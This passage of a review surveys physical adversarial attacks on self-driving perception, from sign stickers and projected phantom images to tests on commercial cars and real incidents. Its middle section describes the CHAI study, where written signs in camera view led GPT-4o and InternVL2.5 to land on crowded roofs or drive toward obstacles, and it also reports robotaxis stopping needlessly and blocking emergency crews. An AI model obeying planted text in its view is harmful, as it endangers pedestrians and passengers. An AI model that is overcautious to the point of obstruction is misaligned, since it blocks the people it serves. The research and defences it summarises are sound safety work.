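Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they tested their attack under favourable conditions. They had full knowledge of the classifiers and left open whether the attack would work without it, although they argued that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering. They also cropped every picture by hand, so that the sign filled about as much of the frame as in the pictures used to design the stickers. When they cropped more loosely and partly at random, the share of pictures that received the intended wrong label fell to about 70 per cent for LISA-CNN and 60 per cent for GTSRB-CNN. The share that received any wrong label was still 90 and 100 per cent, respectively. The second pair of figures is more relevant to safety, since a car that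 mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may also fail to stop.

The cropping became the centre of a dispute, because a car has nobody to do it.

### The objection that cars move

The dispute had begun in July 2017, over the older kind of attack. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an alteration might fool a model from one distance but not from most others, so a car approaching a stop sign would recognise it in most frames.

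They altered photographs of stop signs to defeat YOLO, a widely used detector, printed the signs on ordinary office paper and photographed them again. From half a metre, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered by the many-small-steps method. From 1.5 metres, it found 28 and 27 per cent respectively. The paper signs were small, so these distances correspond to a few metres from a real one. The attack made almost no difference at the longer distance, but YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs there too, so the attack had fewer detections to prevent.

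But they also found that signs altered to fool a classifier, which had coarser patterns, could work better from farther away. With one set, YOLO found 70 per cent as many altered signs as unaltered ones at half a metre, and 23 per cent as many at 1.5 metres. This still fits the claim that each pattern works best at a particular distance, but it means that distance does not always protect the car.

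They also attached large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others.

The title was bolder than the paper's conclusions. Lu and colleagues conceded that their method of attacking a detector was not ideal, because much of it was directed at outputs unrelated to stop signs. They also had not tried to make a pattern that worked from many viewpoints. They asked whether anyone could, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

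Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Like Eykholt's team, they averaged over many views, but they simulated all of them. If *t* is a random change of view, such as a rotation or a shift in lighting, they looked for the altered object *x′* that maximises

𝔼ₜ[ log *P*(*y\** | *t*(*x′*)) ] − *λ* 𝔼ₜ[ *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ]

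The first part is the average log-probability of the wrong label. The second penalises visible difference from the original, measured after the change of view because the object's appearance to the camera is what matters.

They then 3D-printed a toy turtle and a baseball in colour and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. They had picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the attack did not depend on the objects resembling those things.

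The turtle experiment answered the point about moving cameras, at least for classifiers. However, a pattern that works from a wider range of views generally has to be more visible. The experiment also did not test a car's real task, because the turtle was the main object in each picture and the model did not have to find it.

### The objection that cars use detectors

In October 2017 Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos that Eykholt's team had published. Both detectors recognised the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Most of the paper explains why a result about a classifier might not carry over to a detector.

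A detector has to draw its own box around each object, and it does this imprecisely. Researchers usually count a box as correct if

*A*(overlap) / *A*(union) ≥ 0.5

where the overlap is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, and the union is the area that they cover together. A box can pass this test and still be well off centre. The part of the detector that assigns labels therefore encounters the same sign in many positions within the box, and a pattern has to survive all of them. Cropping by hand removes this variation. Resizing each crop to a standard size also removes most of the effect of distance, which the stickers were supposed to withstand.

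They also pointed out that Eykholt's classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to influence. YOLO bases each prediction on a larger area, including some of the surroundings, which may help it recognise a sign.

These were reasons to expect difficulty, and Lu and colleagues did not present them as proof that detectors were immune. They correctly claimed that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, and two months later they did so themselves.

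Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, searched for a stop sign pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence across frames from many videos. The pattern worked well on a computer. They then printed three patterns at full size, stuck them to a real sign and filmed them while driving past. The two milder patterns had little or no effect overall. Faster R-CNN found the signs in 65 and 43 per cent of frames, compared with 58 and 48 per cent for an ordinary sign nearby.

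The third pattern hardly looked like a stop sign. It cut the detection rate to 37 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary sign. The real effect was probably larger, because the ordinary sign was smaller and so harder to detect. The effect also varied greatly with the background. Faster R-CNN detected a bright print of the pattern in 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, but in 22 of 24 close-up frames in front of the sky.

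The attack worked only occasionally when the changes covered a small part of the sign, as a sticker would. The paper concluded that having to predict bounding boxes gives a detector a kind of natural defence.

### Stickers that work on a detector

Eykholt's team had released stickers for YOLOv2 that same month, and gave a full account in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, set out to make the sign disappear rather than change its label. YOLOv2 divides an image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. A stop sign goes undetected only if none of these boxes contains one with enough confidence. They therefore replaced the loss with the highest stop sign probability in any box:

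*J* = max *P*(*s*, *b*, stop sign)

where *s* runs over the cells and *b* over the boxes in each cell. Pushing this maximum below the detector's threshold hides the sign everywhere at once.

Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random during the calculation. Lu and colleagues had said that a successful pattern would have to withstand similar changes. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns remained visible from farther away.

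They tested a poster that covered the whole stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. They designed both to fool YOLOv2, then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to see whether the attacks transferred. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
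| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2017 results on classifiers. They include every frame without a detection, even if the detector would also have missed an ordinary sign in that frame. The videos also started only 30 feet from the sign, where a car at town speed may already need to be braking.

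Even so, the YOLOv2 results show that imprecise boxes are not enough to protect a detector. Faster R-CNN resisted stickers much better outdoors. Lu's group had also found Faster R-CNN hard to fool with small patches, even patches designed for it, so how well this defence works seems to depend a good deal on the detector.

By 2018, the two groups agreed that the stickers of 2017 did not fool standard detectors, but that new stickers designed to fool them could. Neither group had connected a detector to a car's brakes. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked one component in isolation and that the effect on a complete control system was an open question.

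### Signs that are not there

The 2018 paper also introduced an attack that made YOLOv2 detect stop signs where there were none. Stickers with an abstract pattern, placed on a cupboard and an office wall, caused false detections in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. The paper called these results preliminary. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) used both approaches against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, a newer version of YOLOv2. It described patterns for hiding stop signs, cars and computer monitors, and others for making people and traffic lights appear.

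An attacker can create a false sign without touching a real one, by putting the pattern on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway might make a car brake suddenly in front of traffic.

Early patterns of this sort looked like coloured noise and would have attracted attention. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, steered a text-to-image generator towards images that looked to people like a company logo or street art but that sign-recognition software detected as a particular sign.

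The generator tends to draw a real sign, and software that recognises it as one has hardly been fooled. In a survey by Ma and colleagues, 68 per cent of participants took the images from an earlier generator-based method for genuine traffic signs. Ma and colleagues therefore suppressed telltale features such as the word on a stop sign. They also let the attacker supply a reference image or a description of the style, partly because the generator had learned little about some signs. Without this help, the attack worked 82.2 per cent of the time for stop signs but only 14.6 per cent for Chinese speed-limit signs.

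In physical tests with varied distances, angles and lighting, the finished method succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time on average. On a test platform that runs a complete driving system, it caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older methods never did. It also transferred between seven recognition models, so an attacker would not need to know which one a car used.

Some recent defences try to tie the recognition of a sign to features that people would name. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) starts with a written description of each sign, such as a red octagon that means a mandatory stop. A language model's text encoder converts every description into a list of numbers, **e**. During training, the sign recogniser converts each picture into a similar list, **t**, and receives a penalty unless **t** is closer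 to the correct description than to the others:

*L* = cross-entropy( **t** · **e** / *τ*, *y* )

where *τ* controls how sharply the penalty distinguishes between near and distant descriptions. Once training is over, the car no longer needs the language model, so recognition takes about as much time and memory as before. The hope is that a few stickers will not stop a red octagon from matching its description.

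### Signs that a model can read

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Developers hope that its general knowledge will help in situations their training data does not cover. Because such a model can read words in the pictures, an attacker can simply place written instructions in view of the camera.

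Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put written instructions in front of the cameras of drones and cars. They assumed an attacker who could display a sign, knew the model's task and standing instructions, and could test signs on the model, but had no access to its internal workings. A sign telling a car to go ahead did not always work. In one example, the model correctly stayed put because pedestrians were crossing, but followed the sign when the same word appeared in different colours.

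The team therefore searched for effective combinations of wording and colour. Their program drew candidates at random, tested each on several pictures of a scene, and then drew more candidates similar to those that had done well. Testing on several pictures, like averaging over views for stickers, was meant to make the attack work beyond the images used to design it. For the drone-landing task, signs tuned to a single picture worked on that picture 84 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent in new scenes.

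They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, it had to find a particular police car, and the attacker put misleading lettering on a civilian car. In the driving task, some scenes had pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The team also printed signs for a small robotic car with an obstacle in its path, and recorded how often the model's answer was to proceed. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows come from pictures the search had not used.

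| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so the attack's success rates overstate its effect on that model. The effect was much greater on GPT-4o, the more capable model. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's superior reading.

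GPT-4o's explanations show where its reasoning went wrong. With the robotic car, it identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but then took the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe.

In a flight simulator, a drone that had always chosen the safer of two roofs landed on the hazardous one in 92 per cent of runs after the team labelled that roof as safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, which would be less obvious to some passers-by, also worked on the driving task.

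Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o obeyed poorly worded signs 6 per cent of the time, even when their colours were well chosen. It obeyed well-worded signs in plain black and white 26 per cent of the time, and signs with the best wording and colours 73 per cent of the time. In the tracking task, well-worded signs worked 87 per cent of the time even in plain black and white.

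The stickers exploit a difference between what people and a classifier recognise, which a better classifier could remove. With these signs, the vision-language model reads the text correctly, as a person would, but mistakenly follows it. Liu and colleagues also list attacks on robots' language-based models that use no writing, including false sensor signals and a printed patch that hijacks a model's intermediate reasoning. Other researchers tried the false signals on a real robot.

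Telling the model to ignore all writing would not solve the problem, because a vehicle ought to obey many road signs. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who hold up signs to direct traffic. Requiring a password would not work either, because the car has no list of everyone who might legitimately give it an instruction.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as agents on image editing and household tasks. To each task they added either a helpful notice, such as one that a microwave was out of use, or a misleading one. A good agent should follow the helpful notices and ignore the misleading ones.

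Although the models could read the notices well, they often acted on fewer than 10 per cent of them, far below the rates for GPT-4o in the driving and drone experiments. One likely reason is that Chang's agents had a user's instruction that conflicted with the sign, whereas Burbano's models mostly had to decide for themselves what to do. Ignoring signs is also unsafe if one of them is a warning. Models with better spatial perception were more likely to follow the misleading notices than the helpful ones.

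Six existing defences made the agents ignore too many helpful notices. Chang and colleagues instead separated the part of the system that interprets the scene from the part that decides what to do, and added a check on whether each notice was reliable. The agents then followed more than 95 per cent of the helpful notices and about 3 per cent of the misleading ones. The household tests covered 100 combinations of instruction and notice from 25 scenes, and Chang's team wrote the notices themselves. An attacker who knew about the check could search for wording that passes it, much as Burbano's team searched for wording that GPT-4o would follow.

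## Tests on driver-assistance systems in cars on sale

Researchers developed most of the sign attacks on models they had trained or downloaded. Carmakers keep their software secret, so an attack on a commercial car usually has to be a transfer attack. The model's output also passes through other programs before it reaches the driver or the brakes. Three groups tried attacks on commercial systems in 2019 and 2020, each on one or two products. The makers replied each time, usually by citing the human driver's role.

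### Stickers on the road surface

Tencent's Keen Security Lab took control of a Tesla through the car's network in 2016 and later studied Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a single Model S.

The team first tried to hide a lane line. When they fed altered images directly into the car's software, heavy noise on the left line made it disappear, but fainter noise had almost no effect. Patches around a real line also worked, and the car's display then showed only the right-hand line. But even the smallest patches that worked were conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The team concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

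Software that can piece together a broken lane line might also detect a line where there is none. Keen's team put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection and let the car steer itself. The software detected the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right, and the car followed them across the intersection into the oncoming lane. The test shows that this can happen, but Keen published no success rate.

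Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless praised the work, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019).

In the same project, the team broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a game controller. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it had already fixed the main flaw with security updates in 2017 and 2018. Tesla treated the stickers, by contrast, as a situation for the driver to handle.

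### Tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee tested two 2016 Teslas that used Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. Its paper *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how the team first designed stickers to fool its own sign classifier. Four of these stickers also made the Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The team then removed stickers one at a time and found that it could get the same result with a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the "3".

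The misreading could affect the car's speed, because a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the speed limit that the camera had read. In the demonstration the car accelerated towards 85 mph, and the driver braked at about 50, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). The tape made the camera misread the sign in 25 of 43 tests (58 per cent), and each time the cruise control set the wrong target speed.

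McAfee presented the result as evidence that attacks designed on an open model transfer to a closed one. The four stickers support that claim, but the tape is weaker evidence because it makes a 3 look more like an 8, an idea someone could have without using a model.

Mobileye made a similar point in a statement to CBS News for *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. It said that the altered sign could also fool a human, and that the company had designed the system to support drivers, not to drive. It added that autonomous vehicles would also use other data, such as maps. A human might well misread the digit, but would probably question an 85 mph limit on an ordinary road.

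Neither company told McAfee of any plan to change the system in cars already on the road. Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs, and the tape did not work on a 2020 camera in what McAfee called very limited testing. Beene (2020) reports in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that Steve Povolny, the head of McAfee's threat research group, thought a real attack was improbable before cars became truly autonomous.

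### Projected people and half-second stop signs

A group led by Ben Nassi at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used projected images, which leave no physical trace on the road. *MobilBye* (2019) describes an attack in which a drone projects false traffic signs. The group's next tests included a Tesla Model X, which braked for a projected person and followed projected lane lines towards oncoming traffic, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*.

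Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested images on two generations of Tesla hardware and the Mobileye 630, a device that alerts the driver. An image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a *Wired* article reposted by Ben-Gurion University.

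In a demonstration described in *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), the group inserted a stop sign into nine frames of a McDonald's advertisement, about half a second of video, and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. The Tesla detected the sign and stopped at once. It treated the sign as real even though the image had no depth and the car's other sensors could measure depth.

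The group later found that a still image was enough. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes how the Mobileye 630 PRO accepted road signs printed in advertisements as real because it did not check a sign's colour or surroundings.

Mobileye told the researchers that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" and that the device had detected an image of a sign, as it should. Tesla declined to comment on the first round of tests because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. They answered that this had not affected the braking or the steering towards oncoming traffic. Tesla later added that Autopilot was for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that many people do not use it that way.

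Charlie Miller, of the Jeep attack, was by then responsible for autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise. He argued that the images would not fool most truly autonomous cars, because their lidar measures distance. This is convincing for a projected pedestrian, since the lidar would measure an empty road, but less so for a stop sign on a billboard, because the billboard is a flat, solid surface.

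Nassi warned that a car that ignored obstacles until a second sensor confirmed them would probably have some accidents. His group instead proposed software that compares several clues, including depth, light and context, before accepting a sign as real.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

These successes came from a few products, and the researchers had chosen which ones to report. Wang, Xie and colleagues made the first large comparison across manufacturers in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not name the models, but they listed five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

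One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack. They chose three published methods for hiding signs with stickers, all of which had worked on models they were not designed for. These were the 2018 method of Eykholt's group, the one in *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the one in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 paper that had also reported success against one unnamed commercial car. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the methods with advice from their inventors.

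They designed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. A person started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a 25 mph sign.

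All five functions worked in every run with unaltered signs. The table compares the attacks' results with the success rates the original papers reported for transfers between research models.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
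| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The method with the best published results did not fool any of the cars.

Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car that read both kinds of sign. The 6.67 per cent is an average over that function, where two of six attacks worked, and four others, where none did. The two-in-six rate is the relevant one for an owner of that model. An attacker who knew which car to target could use one of the two stickers that worked.

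### Signs that a car remembers

One likely reason for the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found, is that some cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its location. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four models cleared the sign only after passing that spot. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object for about three seconds at most.

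With such a memory, a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it, because one correct reading is enough. A false sign has to appear only once. Suppose that a car has *m* independent chances to detect a sign during an approach. If a sticker hides the sign with probability *p* each time, and a false sign appears with probability *q* each time, then

chance that the sign stays hidden throughout = *p*ᵐ

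chance that the false sign appears at least once = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, a sticker that works 90 per cent of the time hides the sign throughout about 12 per cent of approaches (0.9²⁰). The sticker would have to work almost 97 per cent of the time to hide it throughout half of them. A false sign that appears 10 per cent of the time shows up at least once in about 88 per cent of approaches (1 − 0.9²⁰).

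The result depends heavily on the assumption that frames are independent. Successive frames are similar, so a sticker that works in one will often work in the next. In the extreme case, where the light that day determined the result in every frame of an approach, the 90 per cent sticker would hide the sign in 90 per cent of approaches. The real figure should lie between 12 and 90 per cent.

Wang and colleagues extended the formula to stickers that work better at some distances than at others. They divided the approach into *n* stretches and measured the share of frames *f*ᵢ in which the sticker hid the sign in each one. Their estimate for the whole approach is

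*H* = Π *f*ᵢ^(*m*/*n*), with *m* = *d* / (*vt*)

where *d* is the distance at which the model normally detects the sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time it needs to memorise a sign. Because the formula multiplies the stretches together, one bad stretch can ruin an attack that does well on average. The team applied it to stop signs, with each sticker facing the research model it was designed for, and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of values for *t*.

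| Method | Frames with the sign hidden, average | Worst stretch | Estimated approaches with the sign hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

On six other research models, the stickers hid the sign in an average of 39.1 per cent of frames, from which the sign was estimated to stay hidden in 12.6 per cent of approaches. That estimate is much closer to the 6.67 per cent measured on the cars than to the 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Part of the apparent gap between research models and products therefore comes from comparing single frames with whole approaches.

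Lasting memory cannot explain all of the cars' resistance, because the one car without it also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the vulnerable car had it. The carmakers' models may differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the attacks to work, but outsiders cannot inspect the models to find out.

Memory would favour false signs over hiding real ones. The false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked on the model it was designed for in only about a third as many frames as the same paper's stickers for hiding a real one. With memory, however, the false sign would succeed in an estimated 87.6 per cent of approaches, compared with 45.1 per cent for hiding. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, but the estimate fits the results of Nassi's group, whose images needed to appear for only a fraction of a second.

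The formulas do not cover McAfee's tape, which made cars misread one speed limit as another. A car uses the reading taken closest to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, or the one taken farthest away if it keeps the first.

### From a wrong reading to a crash

Even if a car misreads a sign the whole time it is approaching, several other things must also go wrong before anyone gets hurt. *SoK*, the 2025 review of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes them.

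The car may have another source of information, such as a second sensor for detecting obstacles. But only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review were tested against a system that combined sensors. Radar cannot read a speed limit, so a map is the most useful second source for signs. The review therefore treats sign attacks as a threat mainly to cars without map data. Maps could not have helped the cars on the car park roof, because no map contained the temporary signs. Wang and colleagues also found no public evidence that the brands they tested combined the camera with other sources to read signs.

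The next step, tracking, bridges short gaps in detection, so an obstacle that disappears briefly usually stays in the car's model of the road. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian therefore has to keep the detection error going, which is much harder than causing it once. But tracking can also help an attacker by turning a false object that appears in some frames into a steady one.

The planning software then has to react dangerously. According to *SoK*, an attacker who cannot put a false vehicle close enough to trigger the brakes might make it move instead. Software that predicts the false vehicle's path could then forecast a collision and brake while it was still some way off. A car that ignores a stop sign breaks a traffic rule, but it hits something only if somebody is crossing.

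In the cars that Wang's team tested, an attack on a stop sign affected only what the driver saw on the display, so a driver watching the road would still have seen the sign. Drivers offer less protection when the car acts suddenly. McAfee's driver knew the acceleration was coming and had several seconds to notice it and brake. Someone following a Tesla that stops because of a half-second image on a billboard may have less time and no warning.

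### Speed, repetition and tuning

The low speed in Wang's tests probably made hiding a sign harder. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 35 mph about 3 seconds. By the team's formula, the slower car has seven times as many chances to detect and remember the sign. Hiding attacks might therefore succeed more often on a real road than in the rooftop tests, although nobody has measured this on the four cars.

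Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. Testing already took more than two hours per car, and with 30 runs per combination the light would have changed too much for a fair comparison. The team found the low success rate statistically significant for the 30 combinations taken together.

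The attacks were general-purpose designs that nobody had adapted to the cars. An attacker could buy the same model of car, try one pattern after another and keep whatever worked, much as McAfee did with its stickers. The 6.67 per cent figure measures how well published attacks work on unfamiliar products, not how well those products would resist someone who had practised on them.

All four cars had driver assistance, and none was a robotaxi. Robotaxis usually have lidar and detailed maps, which should stop many of these attacks. But they have no driver to correct a mistake, and Tesla and Mobileye both cited an attentive driver as the safeguard in their replies.

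## Recorded attacks and accidents outside the laboratory

Thieves, protesters and pranksters have attacked cars and robots in streets and homes, mostly by simpler methods than the researchers used. But there is no well-documented case of a malicious attacker taking remote control of a moving car. *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* (McManus, 2026), a BBC report, quotes Tamás Pentz of PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian consultancy that tests car security. Pentz said that most flaws in car software turned up only in research and that there were no records of criminals exploiting them, either because criminals lacked the technology or because such attacks paid too little.

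There is no well-known crash caused by a spoofed lidar or an altered road sign, although one could have gone unrecognised. Sensor attacks are common in war, however. In Ukraine, both sides jam or falsify the satellite-navigation signals that drones use.

### A car stolen through its headlight

In April 2022 somebody damaged the front of a Toyota RAV4 that belonged to Ian Tabor, a security researcher, and thieves later took the car during the night. Halfacree, in *Gone in a Minute or So*, describes how Tabor's friend Ken Tindell, the chief technology officer of Canis Automotive Labs, worked out what had happened. By removing a headlight, the thieves had reached the car's CAN bus, and they opened the doors by sending forged messages on it. (McManus dates the theft to 2023, the year in which Tindell published his analysis.)

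Ordinary thieves probably took the car, rather than a hacker who wanted a trophy, as Tindell at first suspected. He recalls in Altium's *Security on CAN bus with Ken Tindell* that a neighbour's car disappeared the same night.

Tabor then searched the dark web and found theft devices on sale for up to $5,400, according to The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring*. The sellers claimed the devices worked on at least 14 makes of car. Tabor bought one and took it apart with Tindell.

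The thieves exploited the same weakness in the network as Miller and Valasek did in the Jeep. The old objection that an attacker could just cut the brake lines does not apply, because a thief wants a car that works. Whoever designed the theft devices did the difficult work once and could then sell them to people with no technical skill. Car thieves are already hacking cars, although Auto Express' *Is car hacking real?* suggests that it is perhaps only a matter of time until criminals turn their attention to them.

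### Attacks through online services

In May 2024 strangers took control of several Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum cleaners in American homes. They used one to chase a dog around a house in Los Angeles while shouting abuse through its speakers. Five days later another robot, in El Paso, broadcast racial slurs until somebody unplugged it, according to the Tom's Guide article *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Nobody knows how many robots the intruders reached.

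Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024) reports that security researchers had told Ecovacs about serious flaws in its robots and app. The company instead blamed credential stuffing, according to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. In credential stuffing, an attacker tries passwords leaked from other websites, in case the owner has reused one. If Ecovacs was right, the intruders logged in with the owners' passwords and could control the robots as the owners could.

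The closest thing to an attack on moving cars happened in Russia on 26 January 2026, when attackers disrupted the servers of Delta, which provides alarms for homes, businesses and vehicles. Car owners could not unlock their doors or silence their alarms. *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) cites local media reports that some engines would not start and that others failed while people were driving. Delta blamed an unnamed "hostile foreign state" (The Record, *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*). The attackers do not appear to have remotely steered or braked any cars. The engine failures are unconfirmed and may have been a side effect of an attack aimed at the company.

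Two months earlier, Porsche owners in Russia had similar trouble without any known attacker. Their cars could immobilise themselves when a tracking module lost its connection, and requests for repairs surged from 28 November. Some owners restarted their cars by disconnecting the battery for several hours. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) reports no confirmed evidence of an attack, but dealers would not rule one out.

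Researchers in Sweden warn that security flaws have similarly shifted from the car's own computers to apps and cloud services, according to Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*. They analysed 413 flaws from January 2022 to September 2024 and found more than a third in outside apps and services, nearly three times the share in earlier studies, according to InternetUA's *Найрозумніші функції вашого автомобіля відкривають двері для хакерів* (2026). These figures count flaws rather than attacks, and a flaw can exist for years without anyone exploiting it.

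### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Their group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services and demonstrated the method in a TikTok video (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The car turned on its hazard lights and stayed put until a technician came to reset it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*.

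AFP (2023) reported dozens of such stops in one week. Mission Local (2023) followed four activists on bicycles, who met at about 9:30 one Saturday evening and reached their third and last car by 10:40.

The activists only had to discover that a cone worked, and needed no computer or knowledge of the software. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that neither company answered when NPR asked why a cone had this effect, so it is unclear which part of the car the activists were attacking. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have detected an object touching the car and correctly kept the car still. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers make driverless cars extremely cautious, so ordinary objects can make them stop or swerve. His research did not cover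 Waymo's or Cruise's software.

Excessive caution would also explain why robotaxis blocked streets even when no activists were involved. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars obstructed rescue operations, for instance by blocking a fire station's driveway or failing to move for emergency crews.

### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

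The two best-known serious accidents involving self-driving cars involved no attacker. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed what the software had detected. The car reported no sensor failures, and its radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software then labelled her and where it expected her to go:

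| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
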